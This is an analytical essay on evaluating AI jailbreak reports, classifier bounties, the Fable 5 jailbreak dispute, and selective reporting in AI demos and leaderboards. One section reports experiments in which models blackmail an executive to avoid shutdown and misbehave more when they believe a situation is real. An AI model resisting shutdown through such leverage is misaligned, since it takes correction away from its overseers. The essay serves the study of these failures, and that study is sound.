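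The bug affected the record of progress but did not make Claude reveal anything, whereas the software fault in the earlier bounty released forbidden text. Still, people who have seen a level counter advance for no reason are less likely to trust the organiser's count of who passed. Latent Space's notes on the episode also list failures by the automated judge and "goalpost moving" among the subjects of the dispute. Anthropic published its grader's error rates after the challenge, which answers part of the complaint about judging.

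Pay also drew complaints, because the challenge opened with no reward. Anthropic said one of its aims was to collect data and improve the method before using it in its products, so entrants were doing useful work for the company unpaid. On the third day it announced the $10,000 and $20,000 prizes. Counting the hours of everyone who tried lowers the average pay from about $15 an hour to at most $5.50. Pliny did not compete for the prizes.

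Pliny had wanted Anthropic to release the attacks it collected so that other researchers could learn from them. Anthropic instead published totals, a chart of how many people passed each level and a short list of the types of attack that worked best. It had a good reason to withhold the successful conversations, which contained detailed answers about chemical weapons, but it could have let an independent group examine them. The company's standing bounty is even more one-sided, because participants need permission to publish, while Anthropic may keep, use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

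### Later bounties and the 2026 successor

Anthropic's May 2025 bounty tested updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ended on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4, without announcing what they had found. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 separate classifiers against cyberattacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, gives detailed results comparing four systems that people had attacked through such bounties. The newer designs have a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. In the final design, a very low-compute check on the model's internal activity screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to this stronger classifier.

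The researchers counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. To count as universal, an attack had to get the model to answer all eight.

| System | Messages from attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Refusals in ordinary use | Relative computing cost |
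|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single new classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation took a self-reported average of 27 hours each to find. The one against the next design took 100 hours. These times cover only successful attackers, so they don't measure how long a typical attacker should expect to spend.

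In its public summary, Anthropic said that the first generation of classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks and mentioned one that outsiders had found. The four universal jailbreaks in the table came later, against an updated version of the same design, so someone who read only the summary would have underestimated how often people had bypassed the classifiers.

Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1 percent to computation, compared with 23.7 percent for the revised version of 2025. The company also reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but these two figures measure different things. The older one is an increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations, and the newer one is the share of traffic that the classifiers flagged in a month of ordinary use. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, in the table, shows a drop of about a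 third from the previous generation. Both intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. That is the lowest rate of the four, at 0.005 per thousand messages, but one case is very little to base a rate on. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 messages should have produced between three and four such vulnerabilities, and the chance of seeing no more than one would have been about 12 percent. For universal jailbreaks the comparison is weaker still:

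4 in 695,000 messages ≈ 1.1 expected in 198,000

With 1.1 expected, a system no better than its predecessor would still have had about a 32 percent chance of showing none. Both calculations treat messages as independent, which they aren't, so luck could explain even more of the difference.

Other changes make the null result more impressive than these numbers alone would show. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, shifted money from partial breaks to universal ones, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. But it also replaced four of the eight questions and used different Claude models across the tests, so it is unclear exactly how much of the improvement came from the classifiers.

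The two-classifier design gives a better idea of what a bounty can miss. Participants sent 569,000 messages without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty then found several, with substantial effort and the help of automated tools. The final system's null result comes from the same kind of bounty, with about a third as many messages. It supports a claim about capable individuals working for a few weeks. It doesn't support the same claim about comparable experts until Anthropic publishes what they could do against it.

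In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first automated attack known to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Skilled researchers took months to develop the attack on accounts exempt from bans, whereas Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled people.

### Did the hackers win?

Many people who followed the public challenge thought the attackers had won. The Decoder (2025) reported that within six days someone had bypassed "all the security mechanisms" protecting the model. It also quoted Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as saying that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic confirmed a few days later that someone had found one.

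The attackers won Anthropic's contest and showed that this version could be broken. They did not refute Anthropic's claim on the first day, which was only that universal jailbreaks would be much harder to find, though a few might exist.

The public challenge couldn't show on its own whether the classifiers made jailbreaks harder to find. For that, Anthropic would have needed a second group of equally skilled entrants attacking the same Claude model without classifiers. Less direct comparisons suggest that the classifiers did help. They cut the success rate of the automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent and that of the replayed bounty messages from 14 to 0.5 percent. UK AISI, whose staff have attacked both layers, finds the model's own refusals much easier to get past than the classifiers.

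A jailbreak can also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test, it got 74 percent of the questions right. Under two attacks that had worked against the earlier classifiers, its score fell to 32 and 49 percent. A novice following such answers would make more mistakes and might not notice them. The researchers find this only somewhat reassuring, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

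The evidence suggests that the defence made jailbreaking harder, at least for people without expert help, but nobody has measured by how much. For a determined person, 27 hours is less than a working week, and copying a finished jailbreak takes almost no time. The added difficulty therefore protects the public only if Anthropic notices new jailbreaks and blocks them before they spread. Anthropic switched off that part of its defence for the challenge.

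Anthropic's original claim fits this evidence partly because it was so vague. "Far more effort" doesn't specify an attacker or a number of hours, so it's hard to imagine a result in February 2025 that would have contradicted it. The company could instead have predicted, for example, that at most 1 in 100 people able to pass the first level would find a universal jailbreak within the week. One winning team among 339 entrants is a rate of 0.3 percent, with a 95 percent upper limit of about 1.4 percent. This result would have been consistent with the prediction but, because the upper limit is above 1 percent, would not have confirmed it. Anthropic would then have known roughly how many more entrants it needed to settle it.

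## Judging a demonstrated failure

In its public challenge, Anthropic wrote the questions, kept the logs and judged every jailbreak. Most reports of a failure come from outside an organised challenge. Someone posts a screenshot or sends a report to a government, and other people have to decide how seriously to take it, sometimes within hours.

### Five checks, in order

Suppose a pupil posts an essay online and says that the school's homework tutor wrote it. The school could ask:

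1. Did this system produce the output? The pupil may have used another chatbot, so the school looks for the conversation in the tutor's logs.
2. Does it happen again? A teacher repeats the request from several new accounts and counts the successes.
3. Could weaker or public tools do the same? If a free website writes an equally good essay, the pupil gained nothing by getting past the safeguard.
4. How wide is it? The technique may work for one title or for every subject.
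5. What would it let someone do? Cheating on a practice exercise matters less than cheating on coursework that counts towards a grade.

The first two answers establish whether the tutor failed, and the other three establish how much the failure matters. This order saves work, because nobody needs to know how widely a technique works if the tutor never wrote the essay. It also keeps the two questions separate. If the school promised that its tutor would never write essays, one genuine essay breaks the promise. The fact that a free website could have written the same essay matters only when the school decides whether to switch the tutor off.

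### Fable 5's launch and Pliny's screenshots

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending software. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had repeatedly called the hacking skills of such models too dangerous for general release. The public could use Fable 5 only because its safeguards were supposed to prevent users from accessing those skills. When the safeguards blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

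According to ITPro, Anthropic said at the launch that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and that outside red-teaming organisations had also failed to find one. By the 3/n rule for time, testers like those in the bounty would probably need at least 330 hours on average to find one. These claims covered only universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company had warned at launch that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

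Soon after the launch, Pliny, who had also attacked the 2025 challenge, announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". As evidence, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what appeared to be the model's internal instructions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's response that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

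Anthropic was therefore disputing some screenshots on the first check and the others on the third. The first check is unusually difficult with Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 may answer a question sent to Fable 5. SecurityWeek doesn't report which outputs Anthropic rejected or what produced them, and only Anthropic has the logs. Pliny could have answered the objection by repeating the attack in front of an independent witness.

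Anthropic also argued that the separate classifiers remain in place even when someone talks the model out of a refusal. That is a fair reply for biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, where the classifiers provide the main protection. It is weaker for psychological manipulation, which the company did not name as a high-risk subject. AISI found a similar gap between biology and other subjects, which Davies attributes to developers' investment in guarding against a few kinds of misuse.

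Pliny's screenshots could not establish the claim in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". They may show that Fable 5 discussed subjects it should have avoided, but nobody outside Anthropic could confirm where they came from, and nobody had shown that they would help an attacker.

Two outside tests published on 16 June were more systematic. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN had counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Hall calls 11 a minimum because testing stopped when Anthropic withdrew the model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and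 three other models voted on every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attacks, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive. These counts are good evidence that Fable 5 sometimes failed, but they don't show whether successful attackers got anything they couldn't have found with a search engine.

### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, also got past Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of Fable 5.

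At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received an export-control order. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

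Neither Amazon nor the government published the report. The fullest outside description is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by its founder, Katie Moussouris, who created bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic had shown her the report privately. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and says it was not a bypass.

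Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reports that Fable 5 identified a number of flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's 12 June statement had mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and no exploit code. If Moussouris is right about the planted flaws, not everything in the paper was "previously known" either. These differences are a reason to be cautious about a developer's first description of a break, though they don't make the finding severe.

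### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on X the next day, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order because he refused. Sacks denied that the order was connected with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government, including its lawsuit against the Pentagon.

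Sacks bases his argument about severity on Anthropic's own position. The company had described Mythos as too dangerous for the public and, he wrote, had lobbied for the government to regulate it as a cyberweapon. Anyone who considers the model that dangerous should treat a flaw in its safeguards as serious until someone shows that the flaw is harmless. An official told Axios that the government was not treating other models the same way because none exceeded the capability level Mythos had reached.

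That reasoning would explain an apparent double standard. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. This jailbreak was much broader than the one in Fable 5, but GPT-5.5 was a less capable model.

Officials may have had a second reason. Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had gained access, though they disagreed on whether the group had used Amazon's jailbreak or reached Mythos itself. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

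Anthropic disputed both the recall procedure and the severity of the jailbreak. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and had not been told earlier about a national security threat, but White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for its cooperation. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if this justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing advanced models.

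Anthropic's strongest evidence concerned the third check. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. For the single exploit demonstration, it tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the exploit. Anthropic had also said in its first statement that other public models could find the flaws without any jailbreak.

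If these results are right, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not have got elsewhere. But the comparison covers only the answers the researchers obtained. Sacks was worried about what else someone might obtain by getting past the barrier. To settle that, someone would have to test the same technique on flaws that Mythos can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published a test of this kind.

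The public evidence favors Anthropic's view of how severe Amazon's findings were. The one outside expert who described the report agreed with Anthropic, and the government has not published anything that contradicts the comparison. The government's demand for a quick investigation was still reasonable, because nobody could have known the result of the third check without running the other models.

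### The new classifier and the return

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic agreed with the Commerce Department to add new safeguards against jailbreaks. The main one was a classifier trained to block the technique the Amazon researchers had used. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

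The figure comes from a static test of one known technique. The fix may also change little in practice, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifier blocks. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was among the models that could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so a blocked user may get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene.

Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier burdens ordinary programmers by flagging harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* lists this among its main points. Anthropic gave no figure, so nobody outside the company can weigh the extra false refusals against the benefit. Moussouris had predicted in June that any attempt to remove the behaviour would weaken the model for defence. Her July follow-up is titled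 "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

### What outsiders could not check

| Check on the Amazon report | Best available answer | What outsiders could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Did Fable 5 produce the output? | Yes, and Anthropic accepts this | The conversations |
| Does it happen again? | Probably, since Anthropic measured how often its new classifier blocks the technique | The success rate before the fix |
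| Could weaker tools do the same? | Yes, according to Anthropic | How many tries and hints each model needed |
| How wide is it? | Narrow, according to Anthropic and Moussouris | Whether anyone tried it on harder targets |
| What would it let someone do? | Find fairly simple flaws and, once, show how to exploit one | Whether anybody had used it in an attack |

Moussouris's support for Anthropic carries some weight. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her to read the paper, and she appeared to be the only expert it chose. A second reader chosen by Amazon or the government would have made the evidence more balanced.

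Readers also have only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, which is that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. A statement from CAISI itself, giving the hours spent testing and the best partial success, would have been more useful than that general description.

### A scale for jailbreak severity

Much of the June dispute was about the word "serious", which had no agreed definition. In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, written with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

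| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

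Assessors score capability gain first. If a jailbreak scores zero, they stop and record CJS-0, however easy, broad or public the technique is. Otherwise, the total score sets the minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for example when no fix will be available soon or when the jailbreak is more dangerous combined with another, but they may not lower it.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. Getting the model to repeat a simple database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

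Anthropic's most useful example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that a vast number of companies used, which became public in December 2021. Imagine a jailbroken model that finds this flaw at two different times:

- In December 2021, the example assumes, no other tool can find it. The attacker gains a way into systems around the world, so the capability gain is large and the assessor goes on to the other three axes.
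- Today every security scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

The model does exactly the same thing in both cases. The rating changes because the attacker's other options have changed.

The example also shows why the total is only a minimum. A technique that finds only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, even in 2021, so the total could be too low. The draft lets assessors raise the level when one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

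### Should developers write the scale?

The first objection is to the rule that zero capability gain ends the scoring. Applying it requires a comparison between the jailbroken model and other tools, which at present the developer usually makes. The developer chooses the comparison models, the number of attempts and how much help each one gets. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon finding would have scored CJS-0 under this rule, and the assessment would have ended there. Anthropic published the draft within weeks of losing access to its best selling point, a publicly available Mythos-class model, over that same finding. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are helping to write the scale, all sell access to Fable 5 through their cloud services. These interests give some weight to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's warning that developers have reason to play down severity.

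Another problem is that the baseline moves. Suppose three companies release models that can plan the same damaging attack when jailbroken. If attackers can already jailbreak all three easily, a new jailbreak for any one of them gives attackers no new ability and rates CJS-0, even though the public is in more danger than before the three releases. Because the scale measures only what one more jailbreak adds, it is suitable for deciding which reported jailbreak to fix first, but a government deciding whether companies should release such models needs to know the total risk.

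Anthropic replies that the alternative in June was to have no standard. Developers couldn't agree on which reports were urgent, and governments had no agreed point at which to act. Developers also have the logs and know their models best. The draft limits their discretion by forbidding them to lower a score, and Anthropic has asked academics, governments and civil society for criticism.

Both arguments can be right, because the objection is mostly about who does the scoring. The four axes are sensible, and a critic could use them as easily as a developer. Ordinary software has a comparable scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and whoever finds a flaw and the company responsible for it sometimes publish different scores. AI developers could allow competing scores too, by publishing their score on each axis and letting an outside body such as AISI or CAISI run the comparison with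 weaker tools, which matters most when the developer wants to record a zero.

### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, so outsiders could not begin to check the claim. They had no output to trace and nothing to rerun, and they didn't know which requests the jailbreak had worked on or what Pliny meant by "universal".

There are good reasons to keep a universal jailbreak private, so Pliny's secrecy does not count against the claim to have one for Fable 5. Pliny's record makes the claim more believable than a stranger's would be, and Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. FAR.AI's tests of the model that month found none, but they left out adaptive attacks, so they don't contradict Pliny. A judge can reasonably record the claim as possible but untested, and should not count it as a confirmed break.

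Pliny could have made the claim testable without publishing the technique, for instance by letting an independent evaluator choose new questions and watch the model answer them. Researchers have few established ways to arrange such a test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that they still lacked a safe and reliable way even to tell companies about jailbreaks. Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyberattack jailbreaks was open by then, but the company judges the reports itself.

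### Staged failures and the blackmail experiments

Researchers sometimes build a situation to see whether a model will misbehave without an attacker. Anthropic published the best-known example in May 2025, using Claude Opus 4. The model played an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs it threatened to expose the affair, even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could either use blackmail or accept its replacement.

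*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Each model controlled a company's email account and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers ran the main scenario 100 times per model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

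The experiments do well on the first two checks. The researchers ran the models themselves, repeated each test and released their code. A result seen in 96 of 100 runs has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 90 to 98 percent. This estimate applies only to further runs of the same scenario.

For this kind of claim, the third check has to change to a comparison with the same model in the same office when nothing threatens it, because it hardly matters whether a weaker tool could also write a threatening email. Lynch and colleagues ran that control, and blackmail nearly disappeared when they removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where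 it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else in the model's reasoning may explain part of the gap.

A few weeks later, researchers at AISI criticised this whole field of work. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and enthusiasts took this as a new word. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs copied ones his teacher had just made. Researchers who hoped to find language had read too much into striking anecdotes.

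Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in studies of AI. They object to tests without proper control conditions, to vague hypotheses and to the use of words such as "wants" and "pretends", which assumes the conclusion. They also discuss the story that GPT-4 lied to a hired worker about having poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Many people who retold it left out how much the human testers had guided the model.

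The criticism applies only partly to the blackmail experiments. A hundred runs on each of 16 models are more than an anecdote, and the researchers included a control. But they placed the secret affair and the planned shutdown close together in a short set of emails and removed the gentler options. They acknowledged that this was artificial and said they knew of no such case in real use. A model trained on fiction might also continue the story the way its details suggest. The results alone can't distinguish that explanation from a general tendency to resist shutdown.

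Defenders reply that the scenario was meant to show what can happen, and one convincing case is enough for that. Car makers run crash tests without treating the results as an estimate of how often cars crash. If a company plans to give an agent control of its email with little supervision, it is useful to know that the agent could act against an employee. It also doesn't matter much to the victim whether the agent wanted to survive or was continuing a familiar story.

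This defence is sound as long as nobody then quotes 96 percent as a frequency. How often blackmail happens in real use depends on two quantities:

frequency = chance that such a situation arises × chance of blackmail when it does

The experiments estimate only how often a model fails once the situation arises, and only for one version of the situation. If a comparable situation arose in one of every ten million office tasks (an invented figure), a failure rate of 96 percent would produce about 96 failures in a billion tasks, and if it never arose, there would be none. To estimate how often such situations arise, developers would have to search records of real use for similar conflicts.

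Researchers can help readers by reporting how many scenarios they tried before choosing the one they published. If they tried forty and the model blackmailed someone in one, they have still shown that it is capable of blackmail, but readers need the other thirty-nine results to know how it usually behaves under pressure.

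## Telling evidence from marketing

A researcher who tries forty scenarios and publishes only the one that worked can mislead readers without writing anything false. A company with a product to sell has even more reason to do this. It can cherry-pick the system the audience sees, the tasks the system attempts, the runs that count and the results it publishes. The maker of the homework tutor could demonstrate a strict version that no pupil ever gets, pick essay titles that the tutor happens to refuse, keep filming until a run goes well, or run five tests and report only one.

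### The arithmetic of picking the best trial

Suppose a mediocre tutor has an even chance of looking good in any one trial. If its maker runs five independent trials in private, the chance that at least one looks good is

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32 ≈ 97%

The same formula gives the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get through.

How much a good result should change a judge's opinion depends on how the maker chose that result. Suppose a good tutor looks good in 90 percent of trials, and the judge initially thinks the tutor is equally likely to be good or mediocre.

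| What the maker does | Chance of this if the tutor is good | Chance of this if it is mediocre | Belief that the tutor is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces one trial in advance, and it looks good | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Runs five trials and publishes only one that looks good | Over 99.9% | 97% | 51% |
| Runs five trials and publishes all of them, and all look good | 59% | 3% | 95% |

The maker did the same amount of testing in the second and third rows, but publishing everything turned nearly worthless evidence into strong evidence. A reader who sees one good result can't tell the first row from the second unless the maker announced the trial beforehand or says how many trials it ran.

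Two versions of the tutor, three sets of essay titles and five runs of each combination give 30 possible demonstrations. If each had a 5 percent chance of looking good, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would look good is 79 percent. In practice, trials of similar systems tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure would be lower.

### Llama 4, Gemini and a self-driving Tesla

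Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is a clear case of a company choosing which system to test. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put the model second on the leaderboard, but Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model it released for download. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, though many readers missed it. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd. People noticed this swap, but a hosted service can substitute one model for another without telling its customers.

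In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and chat aloud about what it saw. When the person silently made three gestures, Gemini recognised the game of rock, paper, scissors. Google's staff had actually given the model still images and typed questions. For this game, they showed it all three gestures together and hinted that it was a game. Google said the prompts and answers were real but shortened, and disclosed in a note under the video that it had cut the delays. It had also described the actual prompts in a post for developers. Gemini completed an easier task than the one viewers thought they were watching.

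Tesla's October 2016 self-driving video shows how choosing which runs to show can hide failures. Its opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a 2022 deposition that the team had mapped the route in advance, that drivers had taken control during test runs, and that a car had hit a fence while trying to park. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, rather than what customers could buy at the time.

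Tesla's filing with California's motor vehicle department gives a rough idea of how much the editing may have hidden. The company recorded 182 disengagements of the self-driving system in 550 miles of testing on public roads that autumn, or about one every three miles. If these came at random, a ten-mile drive with none would happen about once in 27 attempts, so a crew filming for a few weeks could easily record such a drive.

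### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Choosing which results to publish is the hardest form of cherry-picking to detect, because outsiders never see the rest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found signs of it by sampling LMArena's anonymous comparisons from January to March 2025. Companies could withdraw a private variant of a model without publishing its score. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 launch, and Google had ten over the same three months. The researchers found none from universities.

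The team entered two identical copies of one of its own models to see how much luck could affect the scores. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above its true level on average, so a company could gain several places without improving its model.

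Variants that really differ offer a larger gain. Two versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper's estimates of how large the advantage can become are less reliable, because one passage gives about 100 points for ten variants and another gives about 50 points for twenty.

LMArena disputed the study. It said it had published information about testing unreleased models since March 2024, and that it lists scores only for models the public can use. It also rejected the simulations, arguing by analogy that nobody calls it unfair when the best shooter in a basketball league scores above the league average.

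That reply is reasonable when the variants differ in quality, since choosing the best is ordinary product development and customers get the better model. But luck can still inflate the winner's score unless the site discards the votes from private testing and starts again. Private entries also give a company more of the public's questions to learn from. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from the site, the largest share raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

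The researchers have an interest too. Many work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their main remedy is to require everyone who submits a model to accept publication of its score, a rule any organiser could adopt.

LMArena measures which answers people prefer, but selective reporting could also produce a misleading safety result. A developer could run private bounties on 27 versions of a classifier and announce only a version that nobody broke. If each version had a 10 percent chance of surviving by luck, at least one would survive 94 percent of the time.

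### Attackers with products to sell

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*, at least three security companies said they had jailbroken it within a day.

| Company | What it tested | What it reported | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | A request for instructions for a petrol bomb | Success after three messages | Protection and testing for businesses' AI applications |
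| Tenable | A similar request | Success after four messages | Software that finds security weaknesses, including in the use of AI |
| SPLX | More than 1,000 attack scenarios | Scores of 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety | Automated red teaming and tools for strengthening AI applications |

These announcements are advertisements as well as findings. After reading that GPT-5's safeguards were broken in a day, a business may decide it needs extra protection, which is what the companies offer. Their commercial interest is a reason to check how much the results mean, but it doesn't make them false, and anyone with an account could have tried to repeat them that week.

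The petrol bomb requests show that GPT-5's safeguards could fail, but they provide little evidence about serious danger because instructions for such a simple weapon are easy to find. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the model was unbreakable. Its report on GPT-5 showed that the model resisted one academic jailbreak test about as well as two earlier models did. OpenAI also cited about 5,000 hours of red teaming. The red teamers may have found the same weakness, and OpenAI may have judged it tolerable, so breaking the model in a day doesn't show that their work was wasted.

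SPLX got its low scores by testing GPT-5 without any safety instructions from the business using it. When SPLX added a basic set, the security score rose from 2.4 to 43.4 percent and the safety score from 13.6 to 57.1 percent. A business building a product on GPT-5 would normally write such instructions, so the higher scores are closer to ordinary use. SPLX also sells a product that strengthens these instructions, and the gap between the scores helps market it.

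Attackers can benefit from selective publication as much as developers do. Imagine that 50 security companies attack a new model on launch day and each has a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5 percent, and the companies that fail will probably say nothing. Readers can't conclude from an announced break that the model is easy to break unless they also know how many companies tried.

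### The charge of "security theater"

Schneier popularised the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University applied the term to AI companies and governments that offer red teaming as an answer to every risk. The researchers examined six red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bing Chat and the one at DEF CON.

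All six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed revealed harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to cancel a release. Only three led to public examples of what the testers had found, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of the six. In exercises with hired crowds, people spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and sometimes kept returning to whichever type of failure was easiest to produce, so the harder risks may have gone untested. Developers often left it unclear whether they had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become a stamp of approval, with the company announcing that it took place and little else.

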